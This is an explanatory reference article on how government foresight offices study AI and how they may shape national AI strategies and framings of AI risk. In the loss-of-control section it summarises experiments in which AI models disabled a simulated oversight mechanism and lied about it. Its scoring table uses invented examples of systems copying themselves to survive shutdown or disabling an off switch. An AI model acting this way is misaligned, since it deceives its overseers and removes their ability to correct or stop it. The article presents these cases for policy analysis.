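# How state foresight institutions shape national AI strategies and attitudes to AI risk

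## What a state foresight institution is

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Governments began making permanent arrangements for it about sixty years ago. Finland's parliament founded a fund for the country's future in 1967, Japan ran its first national survey of coming technologies in 1971, and Canada set up a committee on technological forecasting in 1973. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (School of International Futures, 2021) traces the Finnish and Canadian history in two of its eight country studies, written for the British government. Many states now have a permanent foresight office. Such an office counts as a state foresight institution if government or parliament funds it or receives its reports, and foresight is part of its regular work.

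In recent years these offices have turned to artificial intelligence. Some of their staff write about AI mainly as a race in which their country might fall behind, others write mainly about the harm AI systems could do no matter who builds them, and many do both in the same document. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United States and China all have such bodies, but their standing within the state differs greatly.

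### Foresight and its neighbours

Forecasters try to work out what will happen. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the British Prime Minister and Cabinet, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward. An economist can vary the growth rate to get high, medium and low results, but the model still assumes a fixed picture of how the economy works, and it becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. Foresight allows for that picture to change. The toolkit illustrates this with a cone that starts at the present and widens with time. The line through the middle is the future in which current trends continue, and the rest of the cone contains other plausible futures. *Foresight activities and work on the future*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, likewise describes foresight as exploring possible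 paths, not predicting. In practice the two overlap, as in Japan's foresight surveys, which ask experts to forecast when each technology will arrive.

Strategic planners pick one future and work out the steps and the budget for reaching it. A national AI strategy, meaning a government's adopted plan for AI with goals, money or legal measures, is a form of strategic planning. Foresight should come before the plan and test it. However, the GO-Science toolkit also includes methods such as backcasting, which starts from a preferred future and reasons back to the present, and this is hard to distinguish from strategic planning.

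Intelligence analysts assess what rivals and other threats are doing or are likely to do, often using secret sources. One of their methods, indications and warning, starts with a specific feared event, lists the signs that would precede it and watches for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposed using this method for AI. Someone must first decide which event to fear, and foresight is one way to do that. Foresight teams also tend to be more reluctant than intelligence analysts to estimate likelihoods. GO-Science put such estimates outside the scope of its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

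AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. They are the newest of the bodies related to foresight institutions, and the easiest to confuse with them, since both deal with AI risk. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) counts the British, American and Japanese institutes as the first wave, and describes their main contribution as practical, consisting of structured tests and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Some now have "security" in their names, including the British one, which became the AI Security Institute as its mandate narrowed towards national security. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) dates that shift to the institute's first 15 months. Safety institutes test models that exist, whereas foresight scenarios describe worlds containing models that nobody has built yet. The two kinds of institution do work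 together, and GO-Science wrote its 2026 scenarios with the AI Security Institute.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is the most important risk for telling foresight documents apart. It means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives three conditions for it. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity. A chatbot giving bad medical advice is an ordinary malfunction, not a loss of control, because its operator can switch it off.

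Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment that illustrates the first two conditions. Researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. The researchers remained in control throughout. The fear is that a far more capable system running on real infrastructure could behave the same way and copy itself elsewhere before its operators noticed.

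That is the active version. In the passive version, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, even though no system resists them. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active version, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses one term for both. Readers of foresight reports need the distinction because an office can write at length about over-reliance on AI without mentioning the possibility that a system might evade its operators.

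Experts disagree sharply about the likelihood. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Because the risk has no past record, disputed odds and very high stakes, it is hard to study with a forecasting model and fairly well suited to foresight.

### Three methods

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change. In the version GO-Science teaches, each member of a group of up to ten people writes a one-page note a week on something new they have come across, how it relates to the policy in question and why it might matter. Six weeks of this produces about sixty notes. The group then sorts the signals by likelihood and impact and writes up perhaps four to eight of them, including some that are unlikely but would be serious. Scanners find things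 only where they look, so GO-Science tells them to read foreign-language sources and to go beyond their own field.

A Delphi survey is an expert questionnaire that the organisers repeat in rounds, showing the earlier answers each time so that opinions can converge. Respondents stay anonymous, so a junior specialist doesn't have to contradict a famous one in public. The surveys vary greatly in scale. GO-Science suggests 12 to 16 experts, who first propose issues, then choose the most important and finally rank them. In 2024, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), in its call for answers to the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey, offered experts 836 topics reaching to 2055 and invited everyone who answered the first round to answer the same questions again. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that repeating the questions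 in an earlier survey in the Japanese series brought opinions closer together, above all on dates, and that the expected date became two or three years later for around a fifth of the topics. Agreement among experts of similar background can simply be groupthink, however, and GO-Science warns of this danger for panels with a narrow range of experts or views.

In a scenario exercise, people construct several contrasting, internally consistent accounts of the future and test policies against each. The common method is to cross two important, independent uncertainties to make four worlds. For a project on Britain's climate target, GO-Science crossed economic growth and technical progress with social cohesion and trust in institutions. Officials could then check whether a climate measure would work in all four of the resulting scenarios, which included Slow Lane Society and Atomised Society.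 GO-Science concedes that choosing which scenarios to include is "as much art as science". Its AI scenarios deliberately leave out any response by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. The method's drawback is that it shows a minister with a limited budget what could happen, but not which possibility to insure against first.

The methods combine easily. NISTEP used all three in the survey before the current one.

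### Where the bodies sit

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, sorts foresight bodies by function into those that advise, those that help set the government's agenda, and those that work on a single project across ministries. A body's place in the state is probably a better clue than its function to how it will write about AI.

Offices near the centre of government, such as GO-Science, can reach every department and put their work in front of decision-makers. Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight office, is a borderline case. It reports through the employment ministry, but a senior official from the Privy Council Office, which serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet, co-chairs its steering committee, according to Policy Horizons Canada's *About Us* page. The School of International Futures judged that link crucial to the office's impact. Closeness to government also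 limits what an office can say. Policy Horizons does not publish commentary on the government's policy decisions, so its staff would find it awkward to write that the current AI strategy overlooks a risk. Drawing on Finnish experience, the OECD also warns that a central unit that controls foresight too tightly becomes slow and loses touch with the issues ministries deal with.

Science ministries can offer continuity and many experts. NISTEP, part of Japan's education and science ministry, has Delphi survey data going back to 1971. *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts from a Search of the Delphi Surveys* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025), by two NISTEP researchers, searches the whole series for what experts had expected of AI. The surveys exist to supply evidence for the government's basic plan for science, technology and innovation, so NISTEP asks experts how important a topic is, how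 Japan compares internationally, when the technology will arrive and what Japan should do first. These questions suit people who allocate research money, but they leave little room for an expert to say that a technology should arrive later, or not at all.

Foresight staff in an intelligence service have access to secret material, and their readers include the most senior foreign and defence policymakers. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council wrote the long-running *Global Trends* series, now ended, for the Director of National Intelligence. The reports were read well beyond Washington, and GO-Science still lists the last one, *Global Trends 2040*, among the resources in its *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*. But because intelligence officers spend their careers studying rivals, they are likely to think of AI first as something an adversary might get.

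A body that answers to parliament is freer to tell ministers what they don't want to hear, but ministers are also freer to ignore it. Estonia's Foresight Centre, a parliamentary think tank active since 2017, consults with parliamentary committees but has only an implicit connection to the executive, according to the Sustainable Governance Indicators, a comparative assessment of governments. Arm's-length funds are more independent still, because having their own money lets them choose their subjects and stay with one for years, though they too depend on someone in government wanting the results.

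Finland has nearly all of these arrangements, and they are linked. Once each electoral term, the government sends Parliament a Report on the Future. The Government Foresight Group, an expert advisory body, helps prepare that report and the futures reviews that each ministry writes. In Parliament the report goes to the Committee for the Future, which began as a temporary body in 1993, after a deep recession had made Finns receptive to long-term thinking, and later became permanent. The committee also assesses the social effects of new technology and, as Rosenström notes, once published a book of citizens' essays on possible shocks to the country. Sitra, a fund that Parliament created in 1967 and that still reports to it, funds research and innovation, provides quick analyses on request, and runs the National Foresight Network with the Prime Minister's Office.

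The evidence on how well this system works is mixed. The School of International Futures gave Finland its top mark for impact, and the Sustainable Governance Indicators place it in their highest group for foresight capacity. But the Indicators' entry on Finland also reports that meetings between the central unit and the ministries are sporadic, that the unit's effect on how ministries work is unclear, and that government plans still tend to follow a single trajectory. The praise and the criticism could both be right if Finnish foresight shapes what politicians discuss more than what officials plan, but this is a guess.

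### The bodies compared

| Country | Body | Reports to | Main AI document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Government Office for Science | Advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet | *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 |
| Canada | Policy Horizons Canada | Employment minister, through the deputy minister | *Foresight on AI: Scenarios for an AI-enabled World* | February 2026 |
| Japan | NISTEP | Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology | AI topics in the 12th foresight survey | Survey 2024, results 2025 |
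| South Korea | National Assembly Futures Institute, among others | National Assembly | Reports by several institutes | Various |
| United States | National Intelligence Council | Director of National Intelligence | *Global Trends 2040*, a general report that covers AI | 2021 |
| China | Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, among others | Ministry of Science and Technology | Reports by several institutes | Various |

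South Korea and China divide the work among several institutes, so a single row flatters the tidiness of the arrangement in both.

### Why the reports disclaim being policy

GO-Science prints "This is not a statement of government policy" on page after page of *AI Scenarios 2030*. Policy Horizons Canada said in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) that the contents were neither a forecast nor a commentary on current policies, and did not necessarily represent the views of the Government of Canada. The Finnish Prime Minister's Office put a similar notice on *National Foresight in Finland 2020*, by Pouru, Minkkinen and colleagues (2020). NISTEP's discussion papers, such as Yokoo and Kurogi's *Comparative Analysis of Backcast and Forecast in S&T Foresight 2019* (2020), carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not the institute's.

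The notice is needed partly for the constitutional reason that ministers, not foresight staff, adopt policy. Another reason is that scenario writers have to include futures that no government wants, and GO-Science has to describe them as if the government did nothing. Without the notice, a newspaper could report a scenario of mass unemployment as the official expectation, or as an admission that the government had failed to act.

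The notice also lets officials write more candidly. GO-Science could write that AI might cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The same sentence in a strategy would commit a minister to something. This arrangement also suits governments, which can point to an office that has considered a danger without promising anything about it. A foresight report is therefore weak evidence of what a government believes, though it is good evidence of what its officials were free to write. Some reports go further and give ministers no particular proposal to accept or refuse. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), for example, comes with an explicit statement that it offers no specific policy guidance.

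## How foresight can influence a national AI strategy

Foresight staff say they have no role in deciding policy, so any effect they have on a national AI strategy comes through the officials who draft it and the ministers who approve it. A foresight exercise influences a strategy if the strategy's content, timing or funding would have been different without it. Influence is much easier to claim than to prove, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the exercise. Officials can read a foresight report without changing anything in response, and a strategy can agree with a report without being influenced by it if its drafters already held the same views.

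The effects of foresight also take time to appear. Havas, Schartinger and Weber (2010), in *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making*, sorted them by function and by delay. In their scheme, participants learn about the subject immediately, but new policies are among the slowest, or "ultimate", effects. A strategy published a few months after a foresight report may therefore be too early to show its influence, and one published five years later may show it after everyone has forgotten the source.

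### Five channels

Legislators can require foresight as evidence for a plan. In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 obliges public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a commissioner monitors how well they do so. But the Welsh Government's *Foresight for sustainable development and well‑being governance in Wales* describes foresight there as piecemeal and often ad hoc. In the United States, a House of Representatives rule has required nearly all the chamber's standing committees to do forecasting in their own fields since 1974, but interviewees told the School of International Futures that very few comply, because nobody holds them to account. Among the six countries, Japan comes closest to requiring foresight as evidence, with a survey that feeds into its science plan.

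Foresight can also give departments a shared set of assumptions to plan from. Finland's Report on the Future does this, and GO-Science wants its AI scenarios to do something similar. Two ministries that share assumptions about how fast AI might replace workers can debate spending without first settling that question. But if the shared assumptions leave out a danger, every department that relies on them will probably leave it out too.

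Foresight staff sometimes change which problems officials discuss. Policy Horizons Canada began studying social trends while policymakers were still mainly interested in the economy and national security. By the time officials saw that social trends carried risks, its staff had a framework and a vocabulary ready, according to the School of International Futures. People who worry about losing control of AI have the most to gain from this kind of influence, since officials will not include a danger in a strategy, or fund work on it, if they never discuss it.

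Foresight exercises also have effects through the contacts people make at them. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) reviewed eight projects by the British government's Foresight programme. One of them, on infectious diseases, introduced government specialists in plant disease to specialists in animal disease. Their laboratories went on to develop the Biochip, a handheld device that diagnoses both kinds of disease in the field. University scientists also said that the projects had given them access to senior policymakers. Similarly, an AI researcher who meets a strategy's future drafters at a scenario workshop might be consulted by them years later, though the workshop report would not record that influence.

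Finally, foresight can lend legitimacy to a decision that officials have already made. Da Costa, Warnke and colleagues list a "symbolic" function of foresight, which is to show the public that policy rests on rational information. The flood project in the British programme came close to this. Many of its themes had been "knocking around" in government for years, and an official told Dunleavy and colleagues that the Treasury would not listen to a request for more money without research behind it. The project gave the environment department, Defra, that research, which could still influence the Treasury because it had not yet made up its mind. In a clearer case, a minister would choose a policy and then commission scenarios to justify it. The scenarios might help the policy survive but would not influence its content, and the people involved would have little reason to tell an evaluator so.

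### How to tell influence from coincidence

The flood project is also the best case for testing possible evidence of influence. The Foresight programme published *Future Flooding* in April 2004, and the government published its flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*, in March 2005.

Citations are the easiest evidence to check, but they show only that someone knew of a report, not that it influenced them. When Dunleavy and colleagues searched government websites for all eight projects, about a third of the results concerned the flood report, and many of the local councils in those results seemed to have done little more than post it. The absence of a citation shows almost nothing, because drafters do not footnote workshops or conversations.

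Publication dates are better evidence that a report did not influence a strategy than that it did. A report that appears after a strategy is final cannot have shaped it, unless the drafters saw it early. But a report that appears before a strategy may have come too late to have much effect. The programme's obesity report came out in October 2007 and the government's obesity strategy in January 2008. Three months is so short that the health department must already have been at work, and a senior official confirmed that the project "linked to" work under way there and in the Prime Minister's office.

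Wording shared by a foresight report and a strategy is stronger evidence of influence when it is unusual. *Future Flooding* recommended a "portfolio" of measures, from physical defences to financial incentives, and the flood strategy adopted one. But interviewees admitted that the idea was already in circulation before the project began. An unusual number that appeared in both texts would be stronger evidence, and a copied mistake would be stronger still.

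A changed decision comes closer to meeting the definition. After the flood project, the Treasury put more money into flood defence, while the evaluators found no specific effect on Treasury decisions from any of the other seven projects. The size of the increase is unclear because the evaluators' figures conflict. In one passage the Treasury adds £200 million to reach £800 million over three years, and in another it raises spending from £500 million to £800 million a year. None of the interviewees thought that foresight alone had secured the increase.

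The remaining evidence is testimony from the officials who drafted the strategy. Several said, without prompting, that they had taken the scale of the investment needed from the foresight work. One put its weight in the strategy at "30 to 40 per cent". Another said that without it the department would have done a less thorough job but would have "eventually got round to it". Testimony from the people who produced the foresight deserves less trust. A researcher on a transport project said that the Department for Transport had built the project's scenarios into its business planning, but the evaluators could find nobody at the department to confirm this.

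Even when several of these signs suggest that foresight influenced a strategy, there are two other possible explanations. The same experts may have shaped both texts. Lead researchers on the obesity project also chaired and guided the advisory panels that oversaw the government's strategy, and many of the flood researchers had taken part in the consultations for the government's flood strategy. Alternatively, the government's thinking may have come first and shaped the foresight work. Defra and the Environment Agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001, and the foresight team reused their models and data, so some of what Defra later learned from *Future Flooding* came from its own earlier work.

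Dated drafts can show whether an idea was already in the ministry before the foresight exercise began, in which case the exercise did not supply it. Influence is harder to judge when the same experts worked on both the exercise and the strategy, because expert networks are one of the ways foresight reaches a strategy. The exercise had influence through those experts if it introduced them to the ministry, but little if the ministry already knew them and would have consulted them anyway. Outsiders seldom see the drafts of an AI strategy or hear its drafters discuss their sources. They usually have only citations, dates and wording, which are not enough to rule out that the ministry had the idea first or would have got it from the same experts anyway.

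### What evaluators have found

The 2008 review of the British programme is the most detailed study of its kind cited here. Dunleavy and colleagues conducted about 50 interviews, ran a web survey, and searched websites and the press. They found that two of the eight projects, on flooding and obesity, had consistent, major effects, while the one on the electromagnetic spectrum had low or uncertain effects. The other five fell in between. Survey respondents, most of them academics, rated the programme's effect on central government at 5.2 out of 7, although 27 per cent were not sure.

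Both successful projects finished just before the government published a major strategy on the same subject. Foresight probably has the most effect when officials are already writing something and need material, but the rival explanations are also most plausible then.

The project closest to AI, *Cognitive Systems*, did less well. It brought together neuroscience and computer science and finished in 2002. The evaluators struggled to find any major effect on government policy, and one of its researchers told them, "The corridors of power are far away." It did influence what scientists studied, by helping to shape later programmes at the research councils, which fund British science. AI has since become much more central to politics, so the same result may not hold for a project today.

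In its 2021 study for GO-Science, the School of International Futures looked at foresight across whole governments instead of single projects. It combined eight country studies, based on interviews and a literature review, with a workshop of more than 30 experienced practitioners. Policymakers told the researchers that they valued foresight, but the researchers found it much harder to show that a particular piece of work had changed policy. The School and GO-Science had chosen the eight countries from a longer list partly because they already judged foresight to be influential there. With no failures for comparison, the study could identify what well-regarded systems have in common, but not whether foresight caused policy changes or which features made the difference.

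The OECD calls the distance between foresight expertise and its use in policy the "impact gap" (OECD 2023). Pandemics are the standard example. *The Triple Challenge of Embedding Strategic Foresight in Government*, from the OECD's public-sector innovation team (OPSI), notes that many member countries had identified a pandemic as a highly probable risk before 2020. The 2021 study for GO-Science noted that governments had failed to act on such warnings. A foresight office could also write about loss of control of AI for years without governments acting on it.

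More recently the OECD has worked with Lithuania, Italy and Malta on designing foresight bodies. Its *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government* warns against "institutional mimicry", in which a government copies another country's arrangement without adapting it. The chapter on the three countries, *Assessing the anticipatory innovation governance context in Lithuania, Italy, and Malta*, lists underdeveloped evaluation among the obstacles to building foresight into policy. This work helps explain why officials ignore foresight, but it does not estimate how often they use it.

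Academic reviewers reach similar conclusions. *Success factors for achieving policy impact in foresight studies* (Cox, Swift and Rhisiart, 2015), written for the EU's workplace safety agency, draws on a literature review and interviews with 15 experts. It reports stronger effects on how governments make policy than on the policies that result, and little evidence from the policymakers who were supposed to use the work. Cassingena Harper's review for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found few formal evaluations of national programmes and limited evidence of effects on policy, but some support for the view that foresight helps governments set priorities and reach consensus. In a study covering Flanders, Singapore, the EU and the United States, George describes futures units that too often work apart from the people who make strategy.

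Most of these evaluators have some stake in foresight. The Foresight programme commissioned the review of its own projects, the School of International Futures advises governments on foresight, and the EU agency runs foresight exercises. *Developing the capacity to assess the impact of foresight*, which proposes a way to measure such effects, is by a practitioner who has designed and managed more than 100 projects. Their admission that the evidence is thin is fairly credible because they would, if anything, lean towards finding influence.

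### Foresight in the text of AI strategies

None of these evaluations concerns AI strategies. The closest study is *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), which lists 20 strategies from the OECD's online collection of AI policies, including those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United States and China. Two coders searched each strategy for 12 kinds of objective, eight foresight methods and ten policy instruments, such as research funding and regulation. They scored every pair of items 0 if either was missing, 1 if both appeared without any connection, 2 if the text implied a connection, and 3 if it explained how the two worked together. The coders agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.78 for spotting the items and 0.72 for scoring the connections.

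Economic competitiveness was an objective in 95 per cent of the strategies and ethical or responsible AI in 85 per cent. Drafters usually tied competitiveness explicitly to research funding, but often gave ethical aims vague policy instruments or none. Among foresight methods, expert panels appeared in 80 per cent of strategies, horizon scanning in 65 per cent, scenarios in 55 per cent and Delphi surveys in 25 per cent. Finland, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany best connected objectives, foresight and instruments.

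This is reasonable evidence about how governments wrote their strategies, especially that they gave more practical detail to competitiveness than to ethics. It is weak evidence about foresight, because the coders counted a method even if the drafters did not call it foresight, and almost any government consults a panel of experts before writing a strategy. The figure therefore does not mean that a foresight office took part in 80 per cent of the strategies.

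The data don't show whether foresight influenced the strategies. A score of 3 means that drafters explained a connection clearly, which they could have done after making every decision. Azin and Zandhessami also write of "anticipatory decay", meaning that foresight loses influence on decisions over time. Showing this would require tracking decisions over several years, but their analysis is a snapshot, as they acknowledge. They report a correlation of 0.67 between how well a government coordinates its institutions and how coherent its strategy is. With 20 countries at most and no test of which came first, this is at best weak evidence that coordination makes strategies more coherent.

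The paper also reports that 78, 72 and 68 per cent of strategies show some connections, without explaining how a sample of 20 could produce percentages that are not multiples of five. It describes a third wave of strategies from 2021 to 2025, but only three of the listed documents date from 2021 and none is later. The sample therefore ends before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which many governments rethought their approach to AI.

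The coding scheme also has no category for safety or loss of control, so a coder who found a passage about AI systems escaping human control would have had to file it under ethics, regulation or national security.

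## How to tell concern about safety from concern about competitiveness

A reader has to look at the reasons drafters give for each measure to tell which governments worry about losing control of AI. Two governments can order the same tests of AI models, one because the models might be dangerous and the other because foreign customers prefer tested products.

### Two frames and three neighbours

In the competitiveness frame, the main danger is falling behind other countries. Officials who use this frame count investment, patents, graduates and places in international rankings, and they treat regulation mostly as a burden and occasionally as a selling point. In the safety frame, harm from AI systems is a problem in itself, whatever its effect on national standing. Most strategies contain some of both, so it is usually better to classify individual measures than whole documents. A single measure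 can still be hard to classify. For example, officials can defend a rule that developers must test powerful models before release on safety grounds, but also on three other grounds that are easy to confuse with safety.

National security concerns are about a hostile user, such as a foreign army or a criminal gang, getting hold of a powerful model that works as intended. Vetting customers and guarding the model against theft would help with this, but not with a model that disobeys its own developers. A security official may also conclude that the country should build faster to stay ahead of its enemies, which is again a concern about competitiveness.

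Social harm covers bias, breaches of privacy and lost jobs. People who worry about these treat harm as a problem in itself, which is also the main premise of the safety frame. But the systems involved stay under control. A bank can switch off a biased lending model, and a court or regulator can order it to. A government can therefore have strong policies on social harm and none on loss of control.

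Officials may also want safe AI because people will not use AI they distrust, and AI that no one uses brings no economic gain. Policy Horizons Canada has linked trust to adoption. If trust is the only reason for a testing rule, an advertising campaign that reassured the public would serve the same purpose.

Scholars who study national strategies think the choice of frame has consequences. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews 72 works on AI sovereignty, broadly meaning control over the AI a country depends on. In one of them, Bareis and Katzenbach describe strategies as "performative politics", because governments help bring about a particular future by describing it. In another, Mügge found that EU writing on AI sovereignty has generally given more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to citizens' own control. Tran chose the works by judgement and did not keep a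 full record of the search, so the review is better evidence of what scholars have argued than of how common each pattern is.

### Why counting the word "safety" misleads

Counting how often each government uses words like "safety" is quick but can mislead. A search for "loss of control" finds a match in the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), but the concern there is that Kenya will lose control of its data, much of which sits in foreign data centres. The strategy also includes plans to track "unsafe or harmful AI behaviours", but its examples are data breaches and privacy violations. Neither passage is about AI systems that escape correction.

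Counting words can also miss real concern. A drafter can describe a system that resists being shut down without using the word "safety", and British officials now often write "security" instead, as they do in their 2026 scenarios. Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so word counts in an English translation depend partly on the translator's choices.

Even when a government's language does refer to safety, there may be few safeguards behind it. Digital Action's *New Report* (2026) looked at eight countries in Southwest Asia and North Africa and found that their governments increasingly use the language of ethical AI, while safeguards remain weak, voluntary or absent. Tran makes a similar point about Germany, citing Hälterlein's finding that the human-centred language of the slogan "AI made in Germany" worked within a particular German tradition of thinking about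 markets and the state. Tran accepts that ethical vocabulary can influence practice, but does not treat it as evidence that the people affected have any say.

### The cost test

A better test is whether the drafters would still want a measure if it made the country less competitive. A reader can find the reason they gave for it, then suppose that the measure slows domestic firms or sends investors elsewhere. The risk that an untested model could injure people would still justify the measure. Better sales of certified products abroad would not, and a reason based on trust usually would not either, because the drafters wanted trust for the sake of growth.

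Concern about national security can involve both safety and competitiveness. Officials who fear misuse might accept lost sales but refuse to lose ground to a rival state, because they see a technological lead as part of security. The reader then has to ask which of these losses the drafters would accept.

The best evidence that a government is concerned about safety is a passage in which the drafters admit that a safety measure will hurt competitiveness and adopt it anyway. Few governments are this explicit. They tend to promise a balance between innovation and regulation without saying which they would choose if the two conflicted. It will often be unclear whether a government would put safety first, and a reader should record that instead of guessing.

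One objection to the cost test is that it presupposes a conflict between safety and competitiveness that doesn't exist. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". They may be right in many cases, since a country whose hospitals use unreliable AI gains nothing from having adopted it early. But the test does not depend on an actual conflict, because it concerns what the drafters would do if there were one.

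A government might accept costs to prevent either loss of control or social harm, so the cost test can't separate these two concerns and a second tool is needed.

### A scale for loss of control

The scale runs from 0 to 4. The example sentences are invented.

| Score | What the drafters do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave loss of control out | "AI systems must respect privacy." |
| 1 | Name it | "Some experts fear that people could lose control of advanced AI." |
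| 2 | Explain how it could happen | "A system able to copy itself could keep running after its operators shut it down." |
| 3 | Develop it in a scenario or measure it | "In our third scenario, set in 2035, engineers find that the system managing the power grid has disabled its off switch." |
| 4 | Give a responsible body something to do about it | "The institute will test new models for this ability and report to the minister." |

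A passage gets the highest score it earns, even if it skips a lower step, since a legislator could give a regulator a duty without explaining the danger. But an action counts towards a 4 only if the drafters connect it with loss of control. Otherwise, every government with an AI regulator would score 4. Passive loss of control also counts, but a general warning about over-reliance does not. It helps to note which version of loss of control the drafters had in mind.

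A foresight office usually cannot assign duties, so it rarely scores above 3, while a minister can reach 4 with one sentence in a strategy. A foresight report that scores 3 may therefore contain far more thought about the problem than a strategy that scores 4. The scores also give only an order, so the steps between them can differ in size. The step from naming a risk to explaining it may be small, while the step from a scenario to an official duty may take years.

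The scale was devised for this reference. No one else has used it, and no one has checked whether two readers would give the same passage the same score. It also covers only public texts. Intelligence agencies may have studied loss of control in secret, and some governments do not publish even their ordinary plans. Digital Action could not find Tunisia's AI strategy, for example, although the government and the press had both referred to it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares 117 policy documents with countries' positions in the AI supply chain and finds that in some countries, what the government holds and what its policy names are "two different lists". The risks a government considers could likewise differ from those its policy names.

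Translation can also change a score, most easily between 0 and 1, where the difference may depend on one ambiguous word. Length affects scores because a long strategy gives its drafters many more chances to mention a risk than a short one. A single sentence about a risk scores 1 whether the document has 200 pages or five. Each score should therefore come with the document's length and a note on whether it covers the whole text or one passage.

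### A Kenyan passage, step by step

Kenya's AI strategy, which the information ministry published in March 2025, looks like a strong case of the safety frame. Iluobe and Selvan rated it "Med-High" on safety. According to a paragraph on governance, "AI risk and safety frameworks" will ensure that Kenya develops trustworthy systems that "operate securely and ethically, minimising potential harms". A later table lists what this involves: local ethical and safety standards, audits to enforce them, and a national AI risk and safety institute.

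The cost test begins with the reason for these measures, which is to make AI trustworthy and reduce harm. The drafters do not mention exports or rankings here, and taken alone, this reason would still hold if the measures reduced competitiveness. "Trustworthy" is ambiguous, though, because elsewhere the drafters worry that Kenyans distrust AI and its developers, and that this will hold back adoption.

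The next step is to see how the drafters treat cost elsewhere in the strategy. Where they discuss foreign models of regulation, they want Kenya to choose an approach "while at the same time remaining globally competitive". They plan to start with soft regulation and write an AI law as the technology matures in Kenya. On investment, they propose revising AI rules to create favourable conditions for investors. They do not explain which aim should take priority if a safety audit drove an investor away. The result of the cost test is "unclear" because the drafters wanted to prevent harm, but nothing in these passages shows that they would give up investment or competitiveness to do so.

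The passage scores 0 on the scale because neither the governance paragraph nor the table entries mention loss of control. The harms described elsewhere are either social, such as bias and lost jobs, or caused by hostile users, such as automated cyberattacks and disinformation.

The planned institute does not change that. If the drafters had assigned it to test whether models can evade their operators, the passage would score 4. The institute could take up loss of control later or spend all its time on data protection. The table has columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but none for who must set up the institute. The indicator for this group of measures is the number of standards, policies and regulations adopted, which could rise every year without any system becoming safer.

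Kenya's score of 0 shows that a government can plan a safety institute without writing about loss of control, the risk that most concerns many people who work in such institutes. The score does not mean that the Kenyan government was careless. Few people expect the first dangerous loss of control to occur in a Kenyan laboratory, and the harms the strategy describes are already affecting Kenyans.

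### Thirteen African countries

Iluobe and Selvan's study suggests that the Kenyan passage is fairly typical. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of the Union and thirteen countries, though their introduction counts only twelve. They read every document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the collection too small and too varied in genre, length and language for software to sort by topic.

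For each strategy, they recorded its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement. They also divided safety concerns into two kinds. "Proximate" concerns are near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance and biased algorithms. "Structural" concerns are longer-term, and include AI power concentrated in a few states or firms, weakening human oversight, and advanced systems pursuing goals at odds with human welfare. The structural category therefore covers both loss of control and the market power of large technology companies.

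All fourteen strategies, including the African Union's, scored "High" on development. On safety, Nigeria's and Morocco's scored "High", five scored "Med-High", South Africa's scored "Medium", and six scored "Low". When governments wrote about safety, they wrote overwhelmingly about near-term harms. Iluobe and Selvan found structural concerns largely absent from the strategies and the speeches.

Poverty is part of their explanation, since governments short of hospitals and electricity may treat AI safety as a luxury. They think poverty is an incomplete explanation because some of the harms have already occurred. Altered audio clips helped inflame ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 elections. They also blame large technology firms for influencing which issues reach the agenda. I think their most convincing reason, from the perspective of an official drafting policy, is that near-term harms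 have identifiable victims, including politicians targeted by deepfakes, and fit existing regulation.

Iluobe and Selvan do not explain where a "Medium" rating ends and a "High" one begins, and they do not report having a second coder check their ratings. Their safety rating also covers ethics, governance and risk management, so Kenya's strategy could be rated "Med-High" even though its governance passage scores 0 for loss of control. The rating for Morocco is especially hard to check because Iluobe and Selvan do not list the strategies they read, and Digital Action reported in September 2026 that Morocco had not published relevant policies.

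Nigeria's "High" rating is better supported. According to the OECD, Nigeria's strategy, which Buza and Taha (2026) date to September 2025, provides for an independent regulator and a risk framework that covers economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. "Technical risks" could include loss of control or mean only ordinary faults, so the term alone would not justify a score of 1.

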